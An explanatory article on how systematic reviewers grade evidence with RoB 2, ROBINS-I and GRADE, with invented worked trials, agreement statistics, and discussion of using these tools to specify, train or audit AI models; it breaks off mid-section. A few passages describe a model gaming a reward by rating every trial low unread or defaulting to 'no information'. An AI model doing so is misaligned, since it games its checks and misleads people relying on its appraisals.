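# Teaching AI systems to weigh evidence quality the way systematic reviewers do

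## How do systematic reviewers judge evidence?

In a systematic review, reviewers find, appraise and combine all research on a question by a method fixed in advance. In medicine the question is usually about a treatment, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. The reviewers write a protocol that sets out which studies they will accept, search for every study that fits, and extract the results. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers pool the results in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average. Cochrane, an international network of reviewers, publishes the best-known collection of these reviews and a handbook that many other teams follow.

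Averaging the results of several studies does not remove the flaws in those studies, so reviewers judge each study before they rely on it. Methodologists have built tools for this. Cochrane's risk-of-bias tools are for single studies, and GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is for whole bodies of evidence. Instead of forming a general impression, reviewers answer set questions with permitted answers and follow rules for combining them. Few expert skills are set out so explicitly, so these tools could serve as a specification, which is a written standard of behaviour that developers can use to instruct, train or check an AI model. The models discussed here are large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Many people now ask them medical questions.

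### Reporting, bias and certainty

Higgins, Altman and colleagues write in *The Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials* that study quality has no clear definition. The phrase "a good study" combines three properties that reviewers separate.

Quality of reporting is how fully the authors describe what they did. Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in a study's design, conduct or reporting pushed its result away from the truth. Certainty of evidence is how confident reviewers can be in an estimated effect, given all the studies that contributed to it.

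Good conduct, good reporting and high certainty in the evidence don't always occur together. An experienced trials unit may run an excellent trial but leave half the safeguards out of the paper because the journal has a tight word limit. Another team may describe its trial in perfect detail, but the result is still suspect if patients knew which treatment they had and then rated their own pain. Several flawless trials can still leave the certainty low if they enrolled so few people that the true effect could be large or nil.

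Older appraisal methods awarded points for each good feature of a trial and added them up. Cochrane's methodologists rejected these scales because the totals mixed how well a trial was reported with how well it was conducted, and because the weights given to each item were hard to justify. A trial with a flaw that invalidated it could still score eight out of ten.

### From RoB 1 to RoB 2

Cochrane introduced its first risk-of-bias tool, now known as RoB 1, in 2008 and updated it in 2011. It applies to randomised trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance. The reviewer checks how the investigators generated the random sequence, whether they concealed it, who knew which treatment each patient received, how much outcome data went missing, whether the investigators reported outcomes selectively, and whether there are other possible sources of bias. For each item, the reviewer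 briefly describes what happened in the trial and rates the risk of bias as low, unclear or high. Savović, Weeks and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing the risk of bias*, describe the tool as based on these narrative descriptions. The tool has no fixed rule for turning a description into a rating.

*RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) is the revision of RoB 1 that Cochrane now recommends. Reviewers answer specific questions about a trial, and an algorithm turns the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024), in the current handbook, lists further changes. Reviewers now assess one result of a trial rather than the whole study or an outcome. They can no longer add their own categories, and they follow a stated rule for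 the overall rating, which RoB 1 lacked.

The middle ratings in RoB 1 and RoB 2 look alike but differ in meaning. "Unclear" in RoB 1 often means that the authors left something out of their report, while "some concerns" in RoB 2 is a judgement about the result. Reviewers using RoB 2 record a gap in the report by answering "no information" to a question, and the effect on the rating depends on the question. This difference matters when comparing ratings across the two tools, since most Cochrane reviews published before 2019 used RoB 1.

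### One trial through RoB 2

In an invented trial, investigators randomised 200 adults with weekly migraine, 100 to a daily tablet and 100 to an identical-looking placebo. After three months they asked whether participants still had at least one attack a week. In the published article, they report using a computer-generated random sequence but not how they hid it from the staff who enrolled patients. The two groups looked similar at the start. Twelve people on the tablet and 13 on placebo never supplied the outcome. Among the rest, 22 of 88 on the tablet (25%) and 35 of 87 on placebo (40%) still had weekly attacks. The risk ratio, which is the tablet group's risk divided by the placebo group's, is 0.62.

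The reviewers first choose which result to assess. A trial usually has many, and its result for deaths may be sound even if its result for pain is not. Higgins and colleagues warn against choosing results by the rating they are likely to get, and suggest concentrating on the review's main outcomes. The reviewers also decide whether to assess the effect of being assigned to the tablet, regardless of who swallowed it, or the effect of taking it as planned. Here they want the effect of assignment on weekly migraine at three months. The best analysis for this effect includes all 200 people, each in the group they were randomly assigned to. The trial's analysis keeps people in their assigned groups but drops the 25 without data, which makes it the handbook's second choice.

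They then work through five domains, each a type of bias that the tool rates separately:

1. randomisation: whether chance alone decided who got which treatment;
2. deviations from the intended interventions: whether the trial setting itself changed the care people received, and whether the analysis suited the question;
3. missing outcome data: whether the people without results could have changed the answer;
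4. measurement of the outcome: whether the method was sound and the same for both groups, and whether knowing the treatment could have swayed the assessor;
5. selection of the reported result: whether the authors picked the published figure from several because of what it showed.

Each domain consists of signalling questions, which reviewers answer with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information. A "probably" answer leads to the same rating as the definite one and shows only that the reviewer had to judge without firm evidence. Reviewers use "no information" only as a last resort. For example, if a large, experienced trials unit omits a routine detail from its report, "probably yes" may be the better answer. Reviewers support each answer in writing, where possible with a short quotation from the trial report.

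**Randomisation.** The detailed guidance by Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, contains three questions for the first domain. Was the allocation sequence random? Did it stay concealed until participants had enrolled and received their assignment? Do differences between the groups at the start suggest that something went wrong? Concealment matters because a recruiter who can see that the next patient will get placebo may hold back someone who seems likely to do well and enrol that person later, when the tablet comes up. With "yes" standing also for "probably yes", and "no" for "probably no", the answers lead to these proposed ratings:

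| Sequence random? | Sequence concealed? | Imbalance suggests a problem? | Proposed rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no information | Yes | No or no information | Low |
| No | Yes | No or no information | Some concerns |
| Any answer | Yes | Yes | Some concerns |
| Any answer | No information | No or no information | Some concerns |
| Any answer | No information | Yes | High |
| Any answer | No | Any answer | High |

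The second row is missing from the guidance's mapping table, but the written criteria beside the table give its rating. Human readers fill this small gap without noticing, but it would cause problems for a programmer.

For the migraine trial the answers are yes, no information and no, so the algorithm proposes "some concerns". The table also shows that the effect of missing information depends on the question. Saying nothing about imbalance doesn't hurt a trial's rating, because that question is about evidence of a problem and none has been found. The migraine trial misses a low-risk rating because its paper doesn't mention concealment, which a careful author would be expected to report.

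**Deviations from the intended interventions.** Reviewers look for changes in treatment that arose because people were in a trial, such as placebo patients who learn their assignment and seek the real drug elsewhere. They also check the analysis. In the migraine trial, neither patients nor staff knew who had the tablet, and the investigators analysed people in their assigned groups, so reviewers rate the risk of bias as low. They consider the exclusion of people without outcome data in the next domain.

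**Missing outcome data.** Reviewers ask up to four questions in order, and some answers let them stop early. The first is whether data were available for all or nearly all participants. "Nearly all" means that so few are missing that their outcomes, whatever they were, could not have made an important difference. Suppose all 12 people missing from the tablet group still had weekly migraine and none of the 13 missing from the placebo group did. The counts would become 34 of 100 on the tablet and 35 of 100 on placebo, and the benefit would almost disappear. This scenario is extreme, but it shows that the missing outcomes could have made an important difference, so the answer to the first question is no.

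A fixed percentage of missing data would not be a reliable cutoff. In an example from Higgins and colleagues, 18 of 900 observed patients die, or 2%, while another 100 have no recorded outcome. If 20 of those 100 died, the true death rate is 3.8%, almost double, although only a tenth of the data is missing.

Reviewers next ask whether there is evidence that the missing data did not bias the result. An analysis showing that the finding holds under a range of plausible assumptions would count, and reviewers would then rate the risk of bias as low. The migraine investigators ran no such analysis, so reviewers ask whether an outcome could be missing because of what it was. It could, since people whose migraine persists may stop turning up. If the data were missing for an unrelated reason, such as a broken device that destroyed the records, the rating would again be low.

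The last question is whether such dependence is likely, and the answer now determines the rating. In this trial, losses were almost equal in the two groups, and most of the patients lost had moved away. The reviewers therefore answer "probably no", which gives a rating of "some concerns". If patients had left the placebo group because nothing helped and the tablet group because they felt cured, the answer would be yes and the rating would be high risk of bias.

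**Measurement of the outcome.** Patients reported their own attacks, which makes them the outcome assessors. They did not know which treatment they had received, so the risk of bias is rated low. In an unblinded trial, the same outcome would be rated at least "some concerns", because knowing the treatment could affect how patients report attacks, though it would hardly affect a count of deaths.

**Selection of the reported result.** Trialists who measure migraine on four scales and publish only the most favorable result introduce bias, even if each measurement is sound. In this trial, the investigators registered their outcome and analysis plan before they saw any results and then followed it, so the risk of bias from this source is rated low.

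The trial now has two domains with some concerns and three at low risk. The overall result is at low risk only if every domain is, and at high risk if any domain is. If one or more domains have some concerns and none is high, the overall rating is normally "some concerns". However, reviewers may rate the result high if multiple domains have some concerns "in a way that substantially lowers confidence in the result". The guidance doesn't set a number of domains or define "substantially". The migraine reviewers decide that this exception applies, because poor concealment could have led to the more promising patients getting the tablet, and the missing people could account for most of the apparent benefit. They rate the result high and write down why. Another team could follow the same rule and rate it "some concerns".

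Reviewers may also override the algorithm's rating for a domain if they justify the change. Higgins and colleagues note that concealment may matter less where patients have similar prospects and nobody holds strong beliefs about the treatment. "Risk of bias" means the risk of material bias, which is bias large enough to affect the conclusions. A reviewer who thinks a proposed high rating exaggerates the problem should change that domain's rating, because leaving it high and calling the whole result sound would be inconsistent with the tool's logic.

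*Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* (D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these judgements matter. The team applied RoB 2 to 49 results from trials of remote therapy for alcohol and drug use. Articles often did not mention whether the trial setting had caused deviations from treatment. The team agreed to answer "probably no" unless it saw a specific concern, so results could be rated low risk where an answer of "no information" would have led to "some concerns". The team also thought it likely that people who dropped out of contact had gone back to drinking or drugs. It therefore accepted analyses that counted every missing person as relapsed, and rejected multiple imputation, a statistical method that fills gaps with values predicted from the available data. In that review, this choice made the difference between a low and a high risk rating.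 The team recorded these decisions in its own guidance document, as Cochrane's editors advise, so the standard it applied was RoB 2 plus its own rules.

In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) credit RoB 2 with a clear process tied to the ways bias arises, but they object to its complexity and unfamiliar vocabulary and point to low agreement among its users. They favour ROBUST-RCT, a newer instrument with six core items. With it, reviewers judge whether a safeguard was present separately from whether its absence did any harm, though they have little experience with the instrument so far.

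### Studies without randomisation

For many questions, especially about rare harms, no adequate trial exists, so reviewers turn to studies in which doctors and patients chose the treatment. The main risk in these studies is confounding, because whatever led to the choice of treatment, such as the severity of the illness, may also affect the outcome. Reviewers assess these studies with ROBINS-I, the counterpart of RoB 2. In its second version, they first list the confounding factors that matter for their question and answer a few screening questions to identify studies too flawed to assess further. They then use signalling questions and algorithms to assess seven domains, rating each low, moderate, serious or critical.

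### From one trial to a body of evidence

Doctors and guideline panels need a judgment on the evidence as a whole. For each outcome, GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter in the handbook, defines certainty as the extent to which one can be confident that an estimate is close to the quantity of interest.

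The study design sets the starting level. Randomised trials start at high, and non-randomised studies start at low because of confounding. If reviewers have used ROBINS-I, non-randomised studies may also start at high, since that tool already accounts for confounding. Reviewers should then normally take off two levels for confounding, so both approaches tend to give the same rating.

Five considerations can lower the rating, usually by one level each and by two where the problem is very serious:

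- **Risk of bias.** Too much of the information comes from flawed studies.
- **Inconsistency.** The studies disagree, and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness.** The studies tested different patients, treatments, comparisons or outcomes from those in the question.
- **Imprecision.** There are too few participants or events, and the plausible range for the effect is wide.
- **Publication bias.** Studies with disappointing results have probably stayed unpublished. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of 14 trials of flavonoids for haemorrhoids, most with heavy sponsor involvement, which reported large benefits from only 1,432 patients in all.

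Three considerations can raise the rating, almost always for non-randomised studies. The first is a large effect. For example, observational studies found that the odds of head injury were about 69% lower among cyclists who wore helmets, a difference too large for undetected confounding to explain easily. The second is a dose-response pattern. The painkiller rofecoxib was associated with a 33% higher risk of cardiovascular events at lower doses and more than double the risk at higher ones. The third is when every plausible bias works against the observed effect, as when the sicker patients received a treatment and still did better.

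The migraine trial now joins three others, also invented, of the same tablet.

| Trial | Overall risk of bias | Weekly migraine, tablet | Weekly migraine, placebo | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (the worked example) | High | 22 of 88 | 35 of 87 | 0.62 |
| Second | Low | 48 of 150 | 54 of 150 | 0.89 |
| Third | Low | 38 of 120 | 46 of 120 | 0.83 |
| Fourth | Low | 27 of 80 | 31 of 80 | 0.87 |

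A meta-analysis that weights each trial by its precision gives a risk ratio of 0.81 for all four trials, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from 0.68 to 0.98. Removing the first trial, which carries only 17% of the weight, changes the ratio to 0.86 and widens the interval to 0.70 to 1.06, so that it includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect.

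In this situation, Core GRADE, a simplified version of the system that appeared in 2025, has reviewers sort the studies into low and high risk of bias. If the high-risk studies dominate, reviewers usually lower the certainty rating. If the low-risk studies provide substantial evidence, reviewers compare the results of the two groups. They use all the studies and do not lower the rating if the results are similar, but use only the low-risk studies if the results differ importantly. The migraine reviewers consider the difference between 0.62 and 0.86 important and drop the first trial. A team could also defend keeping all four, because chance alone could produce a gap of that size between trials this small.

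Sorting studies into two groups also requires a threshold, which varies between reviews. Guyatt and colleagues cite one review that counted a study as high risk if it had one high-risk item, another that required two of seven, and a third that required three of eight. They consider a threshold of one or two items reasonable and a higher one questionable. They also concede that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, and they doubt that anyone ever will.

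The evidence starts at high certainty because the studies are randomised trials. The remaining three are at low risk of bias, their results agree, they enrolled the kind of patient the question concerns, and there is no sign of unpublished trials. Among 1,000 people like those in the placebo groups, about 374 would still have weekly migraine. A risk ratio of 0.86 means about 51 fewer with the tablet, but the interval runs from 111 fewer to 21 more. The reviewers therefore take off one level for imprecision, which leaves moderate certainty. They would have reached the same rating with all four trials, because those contain only 301 events and a common rule of thumb is to have at least 400.

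In GRADE, making a recommendation is a separate step from rating the evidence. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) describes this step. A panel first considers what patients value and the smallest benefit they would consider important. It then weighs benefits against harms and burdens, taking into account the certainty of the evidence. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary, and matter most when the panel is advising on whole populations. A strong recommendation needs a clear balance of consequences and, in general, high or moderate certainty. Otherwise the recommendation is conditional. If there were moderate certainty that the migraine tablet helps somewhat, but it made one user in ten drowsy, a panel would probably recommend it conditionally, because sensible patients would differ on whether to take it. Two panels that agree about the evidence may still give different advice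 if their patients want different things.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Since so many steps leave room for judgement, researchers check the tools by having two people rate the same trials independently. The same arithmetic serves to compare a model with a reference standard, meaning the ratings, usually human, against which researchers score the model's own. Suppose two raters sort 100 trials into low and high risk:

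| | Second rater: low | Second rater: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: low | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| First rater: high | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 trials, which sounds impressive until one asks how often they would agree by luck. Both call 90% of trials low. If they handed out labels at those rates without reading anything, they would both say low for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of trials and both say high for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, an agreement of 82%. Kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining distance the raters cover:

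κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa depends heavily on how common each rating is. If the same raters had agreed that 44 trials were low and 44 were high, and disagreed on the other 12, six in each direction, they would still have agreed on 88%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.76.

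The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a measure that is less sensitive to such imbalance. His coefficient, AC1, has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. It assumes that raters guess only on the hard cases, so that luck explains less of their agreement as one category comes to dominate. With two categories, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of trials that the raters call low. Here that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18:

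AC1 = (0.88 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.85

Under a widely used convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and values above 0.80 are "almost perfect", so the same 100 pairs of ratings get either label, depending on the formula. Both measures have weighted versions for ordered scales such as low, some concerns and high. These versions treat a disagreement between low and high as worse than one between adjacent ratings. The weighted version of Gwet's measure is AC2.

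AC1 also has a weakness, because it can be high even when one rater hasn't read the articles. If a second rater calls all 100 trials low risk without opening an article, and agrees with the first rater on 90 of them, kappa is 0 but AC1 is 0.89, higher than for the two raters who did the work. A table of the actual ratings shows the difference. Of the ten trials that the first rater called high risk, the colleague who read the articles also identified four, while the one who didn't identified none.

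## What would it mean to use these tools as a specification?

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it specifies the behaviour OpenAI wants but leaves open how to produce it. RoB 2 and GRADE could do the same for evidence appraisal, because they set out what an assessment must contain, whether a person or an AI system produces it.

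### Five uses of an appraisal tool

The simplest use is to put the tool's guidance in a prompt with the trial report and ask for a rating. The model follows the guidance if it answers the questions that apply, supports its answers from the report and gives a rating that the rules allow. The rating alone doesn't show whether the model did all this. For the invented migraine trial, "some concerns" about randomisation would be correct even if the model had overlooked that the report doesn't mention concealment and had picked the middle option.

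A developer can instead have the model answer the signalling questions and ordinary code compute the rating. For the migraine trial, a lookup table would turn the model's three answers about randomisation into "some concerns". The code always applies the table correctly, so compliance depends only on the answers. Models apply it less reliably. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for both answers and ratings, and even the best model's domain ratings matched the ones its own answers implied only 87.61% of the time.

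The tool can also guide training. Reviewers' published ratings can serve as labels for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task, or a grader can reward outputs that follow the tool. Companies already train models on documents about behaviour. For example, the AI company Anthropic uses its constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, to create synthetic training data and rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). A model that complied with an appraisal tool after training on it would appraise unfamiliar trials properly without the guidance in front of it. A model that had only learned that large drug trials usually get low ratings would not comply, no matter how often its ratings were correct.

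An auditor can apply the tool to finished work, however the model produced it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI audits its models against the Model Spec. Each of the 596 test prompts targets one clause and has a short rubric stating what counts as compliance. A second model reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, then scores the response five times from 1 to 7. A response passes if its median score is 6 or 7. To validate the rubrics, the researchers checked whether verdicts based on them matched people's verdicts on sample responses. OpenAI's models passed on 72% to 89% of prompts, but Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since a trivial lapse counts as much as a serious one.

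An audit against RoB 2 would check that each quotation appears in the trial report, that it supports the answer, and that the rating follows from the answers. Researchers already audit human reviewers in a similar way. D'Souza and colleagues cite a check of 267 non-Cochrane reviews, which found that 81.7% had wrongly rated whole studies instead of single results.

In the loosest use, the model answers ordinary medical questions without filling in a form, and matches the confidence of each answer to the certainty of the evidence. By convention, Cochrane reviewers write that a treatment "reduces" strokes if the certainty is high, "probably reduces" them if it is moderate and "may reduce" them if it is low. One answer can't show that the model does this, because a model that always writes "may" will sometimes be right. An evaluator needs to ask many questions, with evidence ranging from high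 to very low certainty, to see whether the wording changes with the evidence.

### What a good specification needs

Under a good specification, two careful readers who agree on the facts of a trial should reach the same rating. Most of RoB 2's tables meet this standard, but its exception for several domains with "some concerns" is worded too loosely to meet it.

Its outputs should also be checkable. RoB 2 does this well because reviewers record answers and quotations that anyone can compare with the trial report, which isn't possible with a bare statement that a trial "seems reliable".

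A rule can be determinate and easy to check but still useless if it has no link to truth, such as one that rated trials by the length of their titles. Results rated at low risk of bias should be closer to the truth than those rated at high risk, but reviewers can rarely check this because they rarely learn the truth. OpenAI observes that in fields with objective success criteria, such as mathematics, intelligence can often substitute for detailed rules. Appraisal seldom has such criteria. Since nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, a model could follow the tools perfectly and still be a poor guide to which results to believe.

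Covering all the evidence is harder for a chatbot than for a review team, which chooses its question and the studies it will accept. An answer about a food additive may rest on mouse experiments, a computer simulation and a press release, and neither RoB 2 nor ROBINS-I applies to any of them. The tools also have internal gaps, such as the row missing from the randomisation table in the RoB 2 guidance.

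Finally, a specification should be hard to game. If most trials are at low risk of bias, a model rewarded for agreeing with reviewers can score well by rating every trial low without reading any of them. If the rewards favour caution, "no information" becomes a safe answer to almost everything. Trialists who know that software looks for a sentence about allocation concealment could also add one without changing the trial. A misleading sentence can fool a human reviewer too, but one widely used model might make the same mistake in thousands of assessments.

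### What code can compute

Huang and colleagues expressed RoB 2 as deterministic rules that select which questions apply and convert the answers into ratings. These rules cover much of the tool's procedure, but reviewers still have to answer the questions. GRADE has fewer steps that could be written as rules.

| Step | What code can compute | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **RoB 2:** choosing a result | Nothing | Which result and which effect matter to the review |
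| Answering the questions | Numbers missing; order of registration and analysis dates | Whether an unreported safeguard was probably there; whether missing data could matter |
| Rating a domain | The proposed rating | Whether to override it |
| Rating the result overall | The worst domain rating | Whether several "some concerns" amount to high risk |
| **GRADE:** starting level | High or low, from the study design | Little |
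| Risk of bias | The share of weight from high-risk studies | What makes a study high risk; whether the two groups' results differ importantly |
| Inconsistency | How far the results vary | Whether the variation matters and what explains it |
| Indirectness | Almost nothing | Whether the studies' patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes are close enough to the question |
| Imprecision | The confidence interval and the number of events | The smallest effect that matters to patients |
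| Publication bias | Statistical tests, given enough studies | Whether unpublished trials are likely |
| Raising the rating | The size of the effect and any dose-response trend | Whether confounding could explain them |

Code can treat "probably yes" and "yes" alike, but a reviewer must first judge whether a safeguard was likely in place when the report doesn't mention it. If an experienced unit had run the migraine trial, reviewers might rely on their knowledge of how such units work and answer "probably yes" on concealment, which would move the randomisation domain from "some concerns" to low. An auditor who demanded a supporting quotation would reject that answer even though the RoB 2 guidance allows it, so making answers checkable can conflict with good judgement.

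Code can examine missing data more thoroughly than reviewers usually attempt to. In the migraine trial, anywhere from none to all of the 12 people missing from the tablet group may still have had weekly attacks, and likewise for the 13 missing from the placebo group. That makes 13 × 14 = 182 combinations, with risk ratios from 0.46 to 0.97. If the reviewers decide that a ratio above 0.80 would mean too small a benefit to matter, code can report that 29 of the combinations exceed it. All 29 require at least 7 of the 12 people missing from the tablet group to have had weekly attacks, compared with a quarter of those observed. Someone still has to choose the 0.80 and decide whether so high a rate among the missing people is plausible, given why they left.

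Review teams often turn this kind of judgement into a local rule. D'Souza and colleagues did so for trials in which the therapy included monitoring of alcohol or drug use. They reasoned that patients who tracked their use would recall it better than the control group, so they answered that measurement of self-reported outcomes could have differed between the groups. That answer made a rating of high risk of bias possible, where "no information" would have led to "some concerns". A general appraisal guide could not contain this rule, because it depends on what these particular therapies involve.

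Local rules can also conflict. One entry in D'Souza and colleagues' published table allows only "some concerns" or high for the domain on deviations if therapists knew who was receiving the therapy. The next entry allows a low rating if there is no sign that the trial setting caused deviations, as does RoB 2's algorithm. Reviewers can resolve such a conflict in a meeting, but a model with both entries in its prompt cannot obey both, and may follow one for some trials and the other for the rest.

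### Judgement and formula

Supporters of explicit criteria argue that developers can't reliably train or check a behaviour that nobody has written down. A grader can score a model's answer to a question about allocation concealment, but an instruction to trust good trials more than bad ones is too vague to score. OpenAI defends the Model Spec on similar grounds, saying that a public target lets people tell whether an odd response is intended or a mistake, and that specific rules reduce variation across similar prompts. The company also reports that its staff often reached consensus once they had written the trade-offs down precisely. It expects clear rules to matter more as models become more capable, because ambiguity will cause more harm.

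Huang and colleagues take this view furthest. They describe RoB 2 as a strict pipeline that "eliminates subjective guesswork", and they score models on whether the overall rating equals the worst domain rating. Their background section mentions that some concerns in several domains can justify a high overall rating, but their formula omits this exception. By that formula, the reviewers made an error when they rated the migraine result high, even though RoB 2 permits that rating, and a model trained on the formula would learn never to use the exception.

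GRADE's developers wanted people's judgements to be open to criticism, not to remove them. *Grading quality of evidence and strength of recommendations* (GRADE Working Group, 2004) argued that making judgements systematically and explicitly can reduce errors and improve communication. Core GRADE also relies on judgement, for example by leaving reviewers to decide how many flaws put a study at high risk of bias. A formula that returned only "moderate certainty" would hide decisions that GRADE's developers wanted readers to see, such as how small a benefit patients would still care about.

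AI developers face the same choice for model behaviour in general. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. It still generally favours cultivating judgement, because rules can't anticipate every situation and can lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly. It also warns that training on narrow rules can generalise badly. Its example is a model that learns always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person, and comes to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. Training on appraisal could go wrong in a similar way if a model rewarded for finding flaws in trials learned to disparage research in general.

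Anthropic favours rules when errors have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be robust, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Medical appraisal arguably fits all three, since lives can depend on it, trained reviewers disagree, and sponsors profit from lenient ratings. This is a good reason to let code turn the answers to a tool's questions into proposed ratings, since judgement adds nothing at that step. The case for setting the smallest worthwhile benefit by rule is weaker, because patients differ on how much benefit is worthwhile and a rule would impose one group's preference.

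For steps that need judgement, a specification can require a written reason without dictating the outcome. The Model Spec contains decision rubrics of this kind, which list considerations to balance in grey areas "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty work similarly. However, a written reason is a weaker safeguard when a model supplies it. A human reviewer who overrides a rating has to think of a justification and defend it to a colleague, while a model can easily write a fluent justification for either rating. An auditor would therefore need to check the reason against the trial report and check that the model treats similar trials alike.

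### What companies' documents and medical rubrics leave open

The companies' behaviour documents ask models to be honest about uncertainty but give little help with judging studies. For factual questions, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls for evidence-based information from reliable sources, emphasising the positions with the strongest scientific support. It asks models to express uncertainty whenever it would or should influence what the user does, and to do so more explicitly when the stakes are high. By default, they should use phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages. The five causes of uncertainty it lists are gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear user intent, questions that nobody can settle, and predictions, but not weak studies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false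 or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

In its constitution, which it calls the final authority on its vision for Claude, Anthropic asks for "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", even where the result is in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. A model that departs from an official position needs good grounds, and an appraisal of the studies could provide them, but the constitution has no procedure for such an appraisal. Anthropic gives guidance on weighting search results of differing reliability as an example of the narrower guidelines it might provide, and says it may use some of these guidelines mainly in training without publishing them broadly.

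These passages are mostly about a model's confidence in its own answer, whereas GRADE rates how well the studies settle the question. A model can be justifiably confident about what four small trials found even though the effect itself remains uncertain. This difference affects how to read OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, which puts a confident right answer first, a hedged right answer second and a confident wrong answer last. Suppose only weak trials support a drug, a model states flatly that it works, and a large trial later confirms this. On a literal reading of the ranking, the flat statement was the best response. By GRADE's standard it was a mistake, because the evidence at the time didn't justify that confidence. OpenAI could reply that the right answer at the time was "it may work", but a grader can't determine that without appraising the trials.

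Rubrics written by physicians are more specific. Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians write criteria for the 5,000 health conversations in OpenAI's benchmark *HealthBench* (2025). Each criterion describes something a response should include or avoid and is worth between −10 and 10 points. A model grades each response against the criteria, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. One of the benchmark's seven themes is responding under uncertainty. The criteria are checkable and fit the conversation, but a physician can write them from clinical knowledge without appraising the studies.

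An appraisal tool could supply criteria about the evidence. For a question about the migraine tablet, an invented rubric might award 5 points for conveying moderate certainty, 3 for explaining that about 51 fewer people in 1,000 would still have weekly migraine but that the true effect could be nil, and 2 for mentioning drowsiness. It might deduct 6 for presenting the first trial's 38% reduction as established. A response that earned the points for the benefit and drowsiness but presented the 38% as established would score −1 out of 10. "Some studies suggest it may help, but ask your doctor" would score 0 because it understates the certainty and gives no idea of the size of the benefit, even though it sounds suitably cautious.

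Such a rubric requires a completed appraisal. If Cochrane reviewers or a guideline panel have already rated the evidence, a developer can turn their ratings into criteria. Otherwise, someone has to appraise the studies first. Either way, any errors in the ratings carry over into the criteria.

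## How reliable and valid are the human ratings?

Developers who use reviewers' ratings as training labels, rubric criteria or a reference standard need those ratings to be both reliable and valid. Ratings are reliable if another competent team would have rated the same trials the same way. They are valid if they reflect how far the trials' results are from the truth, which even reliable ratings may fail to do.

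### Agreement on RoB 2

*The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known test of RoB 2. Four raters independently assessed the primary outcome of 70 randomly sampled trials. Their agreement on the overall rating was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24) on a version of kappa for more than two raters. Agreement was highest on randomisation (0.45) and barely better than chance on deviations from the intended interventions when they assessed the effect of assignment (0.04). On the other domains, it ranged from 0.22 for missing outcome data to 0.30 for selection of the reported result.

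The raters had substantial expertise in systematic reviews and spent an average of 28 minutes on each outcome, so inexperience doesn't explain these figures. They blamed the new terminology, the wording of the signalling questions and their own limited knowledge of the trials' subject matter. Agreement on the overall rating is also harder because the worst domain normally decides it, so two raters who agree on four domains can still differ overall.

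Teams can also differ in how strict they are. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, reviewers re-rated 40 trials that Cochrane teams had assessed with RoB 2. The two sets of ratings matched for 80% of trials on randomisation but only 67.5% on measurement of the outcome. The Cochrane teams had rated 32 of the 40 trials at low risk on measurement, while the new reviewers gave that rating to 20. A model trained on one set of ratings would look too lenient or too strict when judged against the other.

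Many published RoB 2 ratings do not follow the tool's guidance. D'Souza and colleagues cite a check of 208 reviews that said they used RoB 2. In about a third, the checkers couldn't tell whether the reviewers had followed the guidance, in some cases because the reviewers had used RoB 1 instead. Of the rest, 69% followed it, but only 29% of those with more than one primary outcome did. A developer who collects RoB 2 ratings from the literature without checking them will therefore include many that weren't made according to the guidance.

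### Agreement between teams on RoB 1

Most older ratings come from RoB 1. Cochrane reviews on related questions often include the same trial, so researchers can compare the RoB 1 ratings that different teams gave it. This comparison matters more than agreement within a team, because colleagues normally settle their differences before they publish.

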